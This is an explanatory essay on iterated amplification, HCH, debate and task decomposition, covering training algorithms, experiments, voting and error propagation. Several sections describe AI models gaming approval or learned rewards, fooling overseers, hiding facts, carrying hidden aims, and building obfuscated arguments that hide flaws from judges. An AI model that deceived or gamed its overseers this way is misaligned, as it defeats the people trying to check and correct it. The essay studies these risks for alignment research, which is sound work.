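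However, nobody in HCH thinks for long, and critics compare it to an infinite bureaucracy whose members all work short shifts. A mathematician who spends ten years on a problem develops new habits and a sense of which approaches are likely to fail. A copy who spends 15 minutes on the notes gains only as much of this as the notes convey. Byrnes doubts that imitators can build up new fields of knowledge, since they don't change as they work, and much the same doubt applies to HCH. The reply in both cases is that understanding can build up in the text instead. This is more convincing for strong HCH, which has shared memory, than for weak HCH, where each set of notes has to fit inside a question.

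HCH and a long-lived thinker are therefore equivalent only for problems that divide into short pieces, like house-hunting. Christiano has said that they are equivalent if all goes well, and that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" would even mean. Training an AI can rely on the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could together do as well as an expert. The comparison with one person also assumes that good intentions last. We tend to expect this of someone who thinks for a long time, but it needs a separate argument for a tree of copies, and perhaps also for a person who lived for 10,000 years.

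### Whether good intentions add up

Hubinger has offered such an argument, based on a property he calls being outer aligned at optimum. A training loss has this property if every model that achieves the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. When developers train a model to copy the amplified system's answers, the ideal result is HCH itself, provided that the training keeps expanding to cover new questions. HCH consists entirely of people, so we can judge it by thinking about how people behave and how they would work together. HCH only has to be trying to do what we want, so it can meet this standard even if it is ignorant or mistaken.

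The argument is weaker for approval-based amplification, in which the model learns to give answers that the amplified system rates highly. Its ideal result is a tree in which people alternate with models that seek their approval. Hubinger does not regard such a tree as safe, because people too often reward flattery and false appearances.

He says the case for HCH depends on being able to tell the people not to do things like running arbitrary programs by hand. But in the complexity proofs they do run such programs, with each person carrying out one step of a calculation that nobody in the tree understands. If the program searched for the most persuasive answer, even kind people would complete it step by step. The proofs of great ability therefore don't apply to the tree described in the argument for good intentions, and nobody has shown how much ability remains once the people follow the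 rule.

For many problems, the only known method is to try many candidate answers and keep the one that seems best. People in the tree who do this, even without a program, are selecting answers for their own approval, so their search has the same weakness as the approval-based version. Developers could forbid this kind of search, but then the tree might fail at those problems.

Human society is also made up of people, and it regularly does things that no sensible individual would choose. The comparison is a little unfair, because the members of HCH share the same values and have no reason to compete with each other. But some of society's failures happen because nobody sees the whole problem, and HCH is designed so that nobody does. Saunders gives an example in which someone splits "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according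 to those values?" Both questions are reasonable, and everyone may answer them in good faith. But the first answer will be only approximate, so the second will be whichever action scores highest under that approximation, which the user may hate.

The copies also share their person's blind spots, so twelve million copies of an optimistic transit planner could check each other's arithmetic perfectly and still be too optimistic. Under Hubinger's definition, this does not count against HCH because it is a mistake rather than a bad intention.

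A further objection is that safety alone is too easy to achieve. If the people in the tree refuse every question except simple arithmetic, HCH is perfectly safe and almost useless, so calling it aligned means little unless we also say how capable it is. Hubinger agreed and claimed only that an HCH of real people with careful instructions is more likely to lack ability than to have bad aims. He also preferred to ask about HCH for a particular person rather than HCH at a particular level of ability, because nobody knows what strange arrangements a given level might require.

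## The training loop and its first test

Nobody can give a person perfect copies of themselves, so iterated amplification lets the person consult the best model the developers have so far. Christiano and colleagues set out an algorithm for this in 2018, writing H for the person, X for the model, and Amplifyᴴ(X) for the person working with several copies of the model. In the notation used earlier for HCH, Amplifyᴴ(X) answers a question Q with H(Q, X). Training pushes X's answer towards H(Q, X). If the two answers matched on every question, X would satisfy X(Q) = H(Q, X), the equation that defines HCH.

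If training worked perfectly, each round would add one level to the tree. An untrained model gives useless help, so in the first round it learns the answers the person would give alone, which is HCH₀. In the second round, the person consults the new model and gives the answers of HCH₁. The full tree may contain millions of people, but each training question requires only one person, who puts a few subquestions to a model that stands in for everyone lower down.

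### Four processes at once

The algorithm runs four processes in parallel:

1. A program draws a question Q from a pool of training questions. The person asks a subquestion Q₁, and X replies with A₁. After k subquestions, a number that the developers fix in advance, the person writes a final answer A. The program stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict what the person wrote, both the subquestions and the final answer.
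3. The program draws more questions. H′ takes the person's place and answers them with X's help, and the program keeps each question with its final answer.
4. X learns from these pairs, by supervised learning, to go straight from the question to the answer.

H′ saves the person's time, because a network like X may need millions of examples, more than anyone could work through by hand. H′ should need far fewer, because it only has to learn how to ask subquestions and combine the replies, while X answers the subquestions. The drawback is that X learns from an imitation of the person, so any habit H′ learns wrongly goes into X's training data.

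Developers have to keep updating H′ with new transcripts from the person throughout training, because the person's decisions depend on the subanswers they receive, and these change as X improves. For example, the person will ignore a nonsensical subanswer but use a sensible cost estimate, and H′ has to learn both responses.

The person does not have to see all the material a question is about. If the question is about a hundred-page design document, X can read the whole document while the person reads a few passages and asks X about the rest. Christiano and colleagues hope that people can split such questions into pieces that depend on smaller and smaller parts of the material, until each piece depends on a single fact.

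### Why the target moves

At the start, X answers at random. The person gets no useful help, so they answer only the questions they can manage alone, and X learns to copy those simple answers. The person can then use X's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer. X is part of the system that it imitates, so each improvement in X also improves its target. In the experiments, X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from.

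This arrangement could be unstable. If X gets worse for a while, the amplified system gives worse answers, and X then trains on those. To steady the process, Christiano and colleagues averaged X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training batches and used that version as the helper instead of the newest one. Early experiments suggested that this helped.

The pool of training questions also has to cover every subquestion that the person might ask. Suppose the pool contained only questions about which of two transit designs is better. The person would ask X what each design costs to build, and X, having never trained on such questions, could not give a useful answer. The pool therefore needs the original questions, their subquestions, the subquestions of those, and so on down to questions that a person can answer unaided. The proportions matter too, because more of a network's capacity goes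 to questions that appear often in training. For real tasks, the developers would start with the questions they care about and would have to work out what else to include.

### A permutation, round by round

One of the 2018 tasks shows the whole process on a small scale. It uses a permutation, which here can be pictured as a rule that tells the occupant of each of 64 numbered seats where to move next, with no two people moving to the same seat. If σ(x) is the seat that someone in seat x moves to, then σ¹³(x) is the seat they reach after 13 moves. X is given the whole rule and has to compute where a person ends up after a given number of moves, from 2 to 63.

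A hand-written algorithm plays the part of H. It can look up any single move and always gets the right answer, but for anything longer it has to ask X. It splits each question by halving the number of moves:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find σ¹³(x), the algorithm queries X for σ⁶(x) and gets a seat y. It then queries X for σ⁶(y), gets a seat z, and looks up σ(z). It can find σ⁶ the same way, with two queries for σ³. It can find σ³ without X by looking up three single moves.

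| Round | Numbers of moves that become answerable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | σ³: look up three moves |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | σ⁶: ask X for σ³ twice |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | σ¹³: ask X for σ⁶ twice, then look up one move |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | σ²⁶: ask X for σ¹³ twice |
| 5 | 32 to 63 | σ⁵³: ask X for σ²⁶ twice, then look up one move |

If the algorithm queries σ¹³ during the first round, X guesses at σ⁶, so the final answer is no better than a guess. By the third round X has learned σ⁶, so the amplified system gets σ¹³ right and X can learn to give that answer in one step. The actual training had no separate rounds, and accuracy rose gradually on one group of questions after another.

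Splitting the question saves lookups only because X is trained on each level before the next level uses it. Without a trained model, the algorithm would have to split σ¹³ all the way down, which takes 13 lookups, as many as making the moves one at a time.

The choice of training questions also mattered. Christiano and colleagues divided the questions equally among the five groups in the table. If they had used each number of moves from 2 to 63 equally often, just over half the questions would have come from the last group and about 3% from the first, which all the others depend on.

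### Five algorithmic tasks

The experiments covered five tasks of this kind, with a hand-written algorithm replacing the person in each.

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
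| Permutation powering | Which seat does someone reach after k moves? | Halve the number of moves | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that | 20,000 |
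| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first step, and ask how far is left | 24,000 |

Training on each task began with problems of size 8, such as a permutation of eight seats, and worked up to size 64. The size increased whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its own training data. Those answers came from the amplified system, so the rule did not require knowing the correct ones.

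X learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a network trained on the correct answers. Amplification called the hand-written algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. X still trained on a huge number of questions, but H′ and earlier versions of X supplied the answers. Generating those answers roughly doubled the computation per question.

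The two tasks with the most complicated decompositions, union find and shortest path, also needed the most calls. In shortest path, some questions never get simpler. To find the first step from x to y, the algorithm asks X that same question, takes a second candidate from X or from a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever looks better. In a tree of copies this would go on forever, as it would if Hugh passed his question along unchanged. Training avoids the problem because the current X always gives some answer, however poor, and the comparison can improve on it.

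It wasn't obvious beforehand that this training would work, because a model that learns from answers it helped to produce might settle on wrong answers that agree with each other. The experiments showed that this need not happen when the decomposition is correct. Christiano and colleagues say that the results do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that humans would produce. They also note that they chose tasks with known right answers so they could measure success, whereas the method is meant for tasks without them. And they could list every possible subquestion in advance, which made the pool of training questions easy to design.

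In these experiments, learning to split a task took much less data than learning to do it. The researchers do expect this result to carry over, because splitting a task with X's help is strictly easier than solving it without X. But H′ only had to learn a few fixed rules here. A planner may divide up each transit proposal differently, and the researchers expect realistic tasks to need far more examples. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) listed iterated amplification among the techniques not yet evaluated on realistic tasks.

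### Copying, approval and learned rewards

In these experiments X learned to reproduce the amplified system's answers, so they are a case of imitative amplification. Hubinger notes that this would lead exactly to HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Any real model will fall short, possibly in unhelpful ways, like the robot whose best imitation of a person was to always knock the blocks over. Christiano made that argument mainly with amplified systems in mind, which are harder to copy than a person because they are always somewhat more capable than the model being trained to copy them.

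Hubinger also mentions a subtler risk, which arises because X's subanswers influence the answers that X will later have to predict. A model that optimized for its future scores could give simple, uninformative subanswers to make the person more predictable. As a safeguard, Hubinger proposes checking that the model is myopic, meaning that it chooses each output by a fixed standard, regardless of the consequences.

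Approval-based amplification, which trains X to get high ratings from the amplified system, could produce a more capable model, because people can often recognise a good idea they would never have had. But it also rewards X directly for fooling the person. Hubinger expects that such a model might be more likely to hide facts or develop internal workings that are harder to inspect. It might also offer ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be bad. The developers will notice if these ideas fail quickly, but if the ideas take years to fail, the method will look better than it is.

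The person can remove this incentive by writing an answer before seeing X's, then rating X's by how close it is to their own. Hubinger points out that the ideal result is then HCH again. But the person would no longer reward ideas better than their own, and rewarding such ideas was the main attraction of using ratings.

A third version adds a learned reward function. The amplified system judges a sample of X's attempts, another model learns to predict those judgements, and X trains to get a high score from that model. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would work this way. The reward model can score far more attempts than the amplified system could judge. But X can exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the person's, as models in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues learned to exploit a weak AI judge.

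Since approval and learned rewards both invite this kind of gaming, why would anyone give up imitation? Christiano has suggested ways to limit the danger, such as keeping the model close to one that merely imitates. His main reply, though, is that developers will have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway. He argues that searching many possible actions for the one the overseer rates highest is so effective that a system that never did it would struggle to compete, and that such a search will find whatever mistakes the overseer makes. This is a good reason to work on better overseers, but the gaming remains just as dangerous until developers fix those weaknesses.

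### Overseers who make mistakes

The hand-written algorithms in the 2018 experiments never made mistakes, but a person in their place would. Richard Möhn, with funding from Christiano, set out to measure the effect of such mistakes. His *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail sometimes, and test whether the whole system fails more or less often than the overseer. If amplification made failures more common, developers would need an extra step to make the system reliable.

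The original code was not meant for other people to run, so Möhn and William Saunders first had to get it working. Möhn then trained a tiny model on easy tasks by supervised learning, with deliberate failures added. The model became more reliable than the amplified system it learned from. This is encouraging, though probably only for random failures, because an overseer who makes the same mistake every time gives the model no correct answers to learn from.

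Möhn said that such a small experiment yielded few insights and that his own errors had made some of the other results useless. He left alignment research in 2020. His report covers only supervised learning, but failures seem most dangerous with reinforcement learning, because training a model to maximise ratings rewards it for finding questions on which the overseer goes wrong.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

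Iterated amplification resembles expert iteration, which DeepMind used in AlphaZero to master chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves for a given position. A search program uses those suggestions to explore many lines of play and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The network then learns to predict the move the search selected, which makes the next search stronger. The search corresponds to amplification, and training the network on its results corresponds to distillation.

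Christiano and colleagues compare both methods to dynamic programming, in which a program solves small problems first and stores the answers in a table for use in larger ones. The permutation task follows this pattern closely, with X in place of the table. Unlike a table, which returns exactly what the program stored, X is a network that can also answer questions it was not trained on, though it can get them wrong.

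The important difference is that AlphaZero has a game score to learn from and iterated amplification does not. If AlphaZero's search misjudges a certain kind of position, it loses games from that position, and those losses correct the network. In iterated amplification, the goal is defined only by how the person splits questions and combines the answers. If the person consistently gives too little weight to a transit system's cost, X will learn to do the same, and nothing later in training will reveal the mistake. Christiano and colleagues say that if developers had a reliable measure of good transit designs, they would not need a person to propose a decomposition, since an AI could search for whatever worked best.

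Where right answers are available, developers can use them to train the decomposition. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, had language models split competition mathematics problems into at least three subproblems, solve those, and then answer the original. The models were rewarded for correct final answers and for splits that led to them. Before this training, splitting made accuracy much worse. One model solved 5.6% of the test problems by ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 0.4% by splitting them. After reinforcement learning in each style, it solved 8.2% step by step and 10.4% by splitting.

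A model that can solve problems may not be able to divide them usefully. Requiring at least three subproblems was also necessary, because without that minimum the model gradually stopped producing useful subproblems and went back to answering directly. These models learned to decompose problems from known answers, but for economic policy or transit design, a person would have to teach them.

### Models that train on their own decompositions

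In some recent methods, a language model splits tasks, solves the parts, and then trains on the combined result. *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tool use, where a model must call outside programs in the right order to handle a request, such as an airline refund claim. The model splits the request into subtasks and reasons through each one. A program joins these pieces into one worked example and discards it if it doesn't match a reference solution. The same model then trains on the remaining examples. Unlike X in the 2018 algorithm, it learns to write out the decomposition along with the answer.

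Training on 40,000 such examples raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 33.0% to 57.5% on tasks that take several turns of conversation. Reinforcement learning, with a reward based on fixed rules, raised it further to 63.8%. Reference solutions take the place of an overseer, and the model sees them while it decides how to split each request. When the researchers removed both the references and some worked examples from this step, the model scored 20.3% on a customer-service benchmark, below the 29.0% it scored before any training and the 37.1% it scored with both in place. Human judgement remains only in the reward rules and in whatever people contributed to the source data.

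*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the version of amplification with a learned reward, and cites Christiano and colleagues for the idea. A model called the Challenger invents a task and splits it into subtasks, a Solver answers each one, and the Challenger combines the answers. A Judge learns to prefer the combined answer to the Solver's single attempt at the whole task. The Solver is then trained to get higher scores from the Judge, and the cycle repeats.

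The method assumes that the combined answer is better, but at first it usually wasn't. A stronger outside model that compared the two answers preferred the combined one in only 21.1% of cases in the first cycle. The figure passed 50% in the fourth cycle and later reached 70 to 80%. Christiano and colleagues had argued that a decomposition only needs to help a little for training to make progress. For a weak model it may not help at all, and the Judge then learns the wrong preference. In the meantime, the researchers kept this training from going wrong by also comparing the Solver's answers with the Challenger's own.

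After ten cycles, the average score on open-ended tasks had risen from 9.6 to 20.8. Without the decomposed answers, it rose to 18.7, so decomposition contributed a modest part of the gain. No human gave feedback during training. The Judge started from an existing reward model, so any human preferences came from that model, and later training could move the Judge away from them.

A model that grades its own work can drift in this way without anyone noticing. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) have one model split tasks, write the criteria for each subtask, solve it and grade the result. They warn that if they rewarded the criteria based on success on the overall task, the grading and solving could adapt to each other, raising the grades without improving the work. They therefore train the model to write criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones,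 and an outside program or a separate AI judge decides which attempts succeeded. A person could decide this instead, as the overseer does in iterated amplification, but only for subtasks whose results a person can check.

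## How errors spread through a tree of subtasks

A person who splits a question relies on other people's answers to the parts, and whoever asked the question relies on the combined answer. One wrong answer low in the tree can therefore make every answer above it wrong, much as one mistake by a black-box imitator can lead it into situations unlike those it trained on. The damage depends on how often individual answers are wrong and whether they tend to be wrong together.

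### What voting can fix

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each step goes wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose three copies try each step and the majority answer counts. A step then fails only if at least two copies fail, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

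All 100 steps now succeed about 97% of the time, for three times the work.

Errors can also build up over repeated rounds of amplification. If a person needs correct answers from ten copies of a model, and each answer is wrong 1% of the time, the combined answer is wrong about 10% of the time. If the next model reproduces those mistakes, another round raises the error rate to 63%. With a majority vote of three on every subanswer, the rate instead falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two. In this example, voting lowers the error rate only if the first model's error rate is below about 3.5%. Starting from 5%, the same procedure gives 7% and then 13%.

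These figures assume that copies fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. The copies have the same weights and differ only in random sampling when given the same question, so they will often get the same questions wrong. Suppose a model always fails at one of the 100 steps and never at the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but all three copies vote for the wrong answer at that step, so the task fails every time. Voting can even raise the error rate. If each copy gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

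### Random failures and provoked ones

In 2016, Christiano treated random and repeatable failures as separate problems. For random failures, he described reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that misbehaves less often than any of them. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, the tree of twelve million people described earlier would contain about twelve failures.

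In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails with probability ε, the chance that two fail together is about 3ε². When only one fails, picking among the three proposals at random would leave the overall failure rate at about ε. The group therefore improves on a single copy if the two sound copies can recognise a good proposal even slightly better than chance.

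Redundancy is harder to achieve here than in computers, where a calculation has one right answer and working machines agree on it. An open question may have many acceptable answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each copy choosing among them at random. If the copies can't recognise each other's good answers, no amount of voting gets the error rate below 1%. In a plan with several steps, the copies also need to share the reasoning behind the first step, so that the others can continue if the copy that proposed it fails. The scheme also assumes that the copies are about equally able, since a much cleverer one that failed could persuade the other two to go along with it.

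Security amplification deals with inputs that make a person fail every time, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Showing the argument to ten copies of the person would not help, because it would persuade all ten. Christiano aimed to make such inputs harder to find by having the copies split up whatever the group receives, as the low-bandwidth overseers described earlier do. This works if every question too simple to split is also too simple to corrupt anyone. The group could then handle a dangerous text in harmless pieces, and an attacker would have to trick the group into putting the text back together.

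Part of this idea can be tested. Christiano estimated that ten people could check about two million simple inputs a year, and that if they looked for suspicious ones, this could be equivalent to testing 100 million at random. He later said that his method of splitting inputs could not work on its own. One reader pointed out that an attacker might also get the group to run a harmful program step by step, without corrupting any of its members.

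### Arithmetic and a million moves

EleutherAI, a research group, ran an early test of decomposition on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The model evaluated nested expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), either by giving the answer directly or by rewriting the expression after each operation. In a second task, each function depended on several values of the function below it, so the number of calls grew exponentially with depth. Here GPT-3 chose the subquestions and combined their answers.

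| Depth | Nested, step by step | Nested, direct | Branched, split up | Branched, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting the task helped at every depth, but accuracy on the nested expressions still fell from 66% to 39% to 17%. If each level had been as hard as the first, the figures would have been 66%, 44% and 29%. The steps got harder because the model had to copy out a longer expression each time. The share of malformed responses, such as those with unbalanced brackets, rose from 5% to 46%. On more difficult word problems, the model scored about 22% with worked solutions to imitate, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suggests that those solutions left out the hardest parts of the reasoning.

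In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) kept the steps small and added voting. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each copy of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned only the next move and the resulting position.

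For every move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of all others. If each copy is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer wins by a margin of k with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If a copy errs once in a thousand moves, a single try per move would have practically no chance of completing the puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Accepting a move only when it leads by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the experiment, the system made every move correctly.

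Since every move needed at least three votes, the run took more than three million model responses. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total computation grows a little faster than the length of the task. But it grows exponentially with the number of moves each copy makes at once. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each copy 10,000 moves at the same error rate would take more than 10,000 times as much computation, because two copies would rarely produce the same faultless sequence.

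Errors were mostly independent. In two tests of the model on the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. One move needed 18 votes, apparently because several copies treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one. Discarding very long or badly formatted responses removed some of these shared errors, since both were signs that a copy's reasoning had gone wrong.

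The result shows that voting can keep a very long task free of errors, but the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan" in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). In a preliminary experiment, the system also chose how to split multiplication problems. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones.

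Even then, answers could be compared exactly, and the method requires that no wrong answer be more popular than the right one. Forecasts by copies of an optimistic transit planner would fail that condition, and adding votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Imperfect copies

Yudkowsky accepted that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. He objected that real copies would be inexact, and that nobody knew how quickly safety would fall as they became less exact. Safety would also depend heavily on how a copy differed from the original. A copy that was only slightly less intelligent would probably be safe, but one that a human judge couldn't tell from the original might differ in any way the judge couldn't detect. He compared this to asking for a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and receiving one that also makes the computer's memory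 send out mobile-phone signals, which anyone who checked only the solutions would miss.

In iterated amplification, each new model is an imperfect copy of a team of earlier imperfect copies. The flaws could be so rare that testing misses them. Yudkowsky imagined a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, a billion of which could be used to corrupt the final answer. A hostile imitator could then corrupt the answer by misbehaving in only one message in a million. He estimated that exposing it would take many millions of samples, each consisting of one person's thinking for a day.

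Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He wanted training to avoid producing models with harmful aims, so that an imperfect copy would be less competent but still harmless. A more capable overseer would examine the model's reasoning, and developers would search for situations in which it might behave badly. He guessed that exposing a bad imitator would take only a small, fixed number of samples. But he conceded that both oversight and this search were hard, and that he would largely give up hope for the approach if either proved impossible.

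In a later discussion, another researcher compared such a model to a person trying their best to help aliens. The person would misunderstand a lot about alien life but could probably still avoid destroying it. This is a good reason to expect honest errors to stay small, but it doesn't help if the model has a hidden aim. One network stands in for everyone in the tree, so all the copies might act on that aim at once, and voting among them would not protect against this.

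### Persuasive messages

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a tree could go wrong even if everyone in it meant well. Suppose someone near the bottom ignores their question and replies with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is correct. A large tree will produce many such messages, and people at each level pass on the most persuasive ones. Repeated selection for persuasiveness may therefore determine the final answer, even though nobody intended it.

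In the earlier tree, where each person asks five questions, the bottom level has 9,765,625 people. If one in a million writes such a message, there will be about ten. If each person in the ten levels above passed up one of their five answers at random, a given message would reach the top about once in ten million times. If each reader instead has a 90% chance of being persuaded to pass it up, it reaches the top about 35% of the time. These probabilities are invented, but they show how an advantage in persuasiveness, repeated at every level, can outweigh rarity.

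Wentworth based some of his confidence on the failures of human organisations. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, replied that copies of one person lack the conflicting interests that economists blame for many of those failures, and can put unlimited labour into checking. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where most people wanted mostly the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He also thought that well-meaning people tend to hide evidence against their own answers without noticing, which makes those answers more likely to spread.

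His examples support the claim that shared aims aren't enough, but a start-up, unlike a tree, can't assign a thousand people to check one memo. How vulnerable a tree is also depends on the question. Someone who asked for 50 × 5,019 will discard an urgent message about something else, while someone who asked what a city should worry about may not. One participant suggested letting people in the tree run experiments, so that they could test claims before false ones spread far. This would help more with questions of fact than with questions about what risks a city should accept.

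### Flaws that nobody can find

In the cases so far, a careful enough reader could in principle spot the mistake. Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano found a harder case while studying debate, a training method in which two AIs each propose an answer and criticise the other's before a human judge. Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to a tree of copies. Debate follows only the disputed branch instead of handing out every subtask, so the judge has far less to read.

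To test this, people played the debaters and judges. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution and thought it might seriously limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

In the standard example, x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one range contains a factor but can't tell which. If the opponent picks a range at random, the dishonest debater splits it again, and the debate will probably end at a small range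 where the claim is true.

The same thing can happen in iterated amplification without any dishonesty. A person might test whether x is prime by asking whether it has a factor in each range of numbers, and a model that could find no factors would answer no every time. If x is composite, nearly all the subanswers would be correct and the transcript would look sensible, but the conclusion would be wrong. The quick test for primality exposes this mistake. A long argument about economic policy may have no such test, and the overseer might be unable to tell a sound argument from one with a hidden flaw.

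Checking a few steps at random offers little protection. To have a 95% chance of finding one flaw among 100 steps, a reviewer must check 95 of them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that every extra check is also another chance to wrongly reject a true claim. A reviewer who mistakenly rejects 1% of sound steps would reject a sound argument 62% of the time over 95 checks. Random checks are much more useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the argument. Such tests exist for matrix multiplication, and in one of Zhang and colleagues' worked examples, five of them are enough. Their calculation relies on assumptions about how difficult each check is for a person, which they have not measured.

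Asking the AI to write out everything a human would need to check doesn't always work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when an AI could verify the answer in a few steps.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the right direction.

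Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover can earn at least a certain average reward against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, some estimator with not much more computing power keeps the prover's average reward close to what its correct answers alone would earn. Developers could therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked.

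The first part requires the honest prover to know the answer to every subquestion it raises. The argument must also be stable, meaning its conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on its parts. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A proof that fails if any one of its 100 steps is wrong has ρ = 100. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error.

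The second part of the theorem does not need stability, so the method errs on the side of rejecting arguments. A prover defending a true claim still loses if every efficient way of splitting the claim is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions of human judgement, where an argument that depends on many imprecise claims deserves suspicion anyway.

The guarantees may require a lot of computation and a very accurate estimator. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks with depth. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, it is about one four-millionth of the largest possible reward, which is 1, and the estimator has to be accurate enough to detect a difference that small. The theorem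 also defines human judgement at the bottom of the tree as correct, so it doesn't protect against people's mistakes on the simplest questions.

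## What happened when people worked on pieces of a problem

The calculations about voting and debate assume that somebody has already divided the problem and that people judge the smallest pieces correctly. Only experiments can show whether people can do either. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers tested this with programming puzzles, reading questions, arguments about films, whole novels and the detection of deception by AI.

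### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought asked volunteers to work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and a working program. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first programmer saw only the puzzle, worked on it for ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor, and left. The next programmer continued from those notes and code, and so on until someone reached the right answer, which the website could confirm. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

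The 103 programmers started 40 puzzles, worked for a combined 48 hours and solved four. This result is not as bad as it looks, because the average puzzle received only 72 minutes of work, and 15 of the chains never had more than five people. The players also varied in skill, and some could not have solved these puzzles under any conditions. Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person, but it had not compared the two rigorously.

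How the relays failed is more informative. The 41 players in the longest chain made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code stayed in the program to the end because it was so hard to find in a ten-minute turn. One player later described inheriting ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and on a few puzzles spent the whole turn reading. The same player got furthest when others had left a job that made sense without the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Factored cognition depends on jobs like that, and the players couldn't always find one. Tracking down a bug, for instance, often meant understanding both the puzzle and the program.

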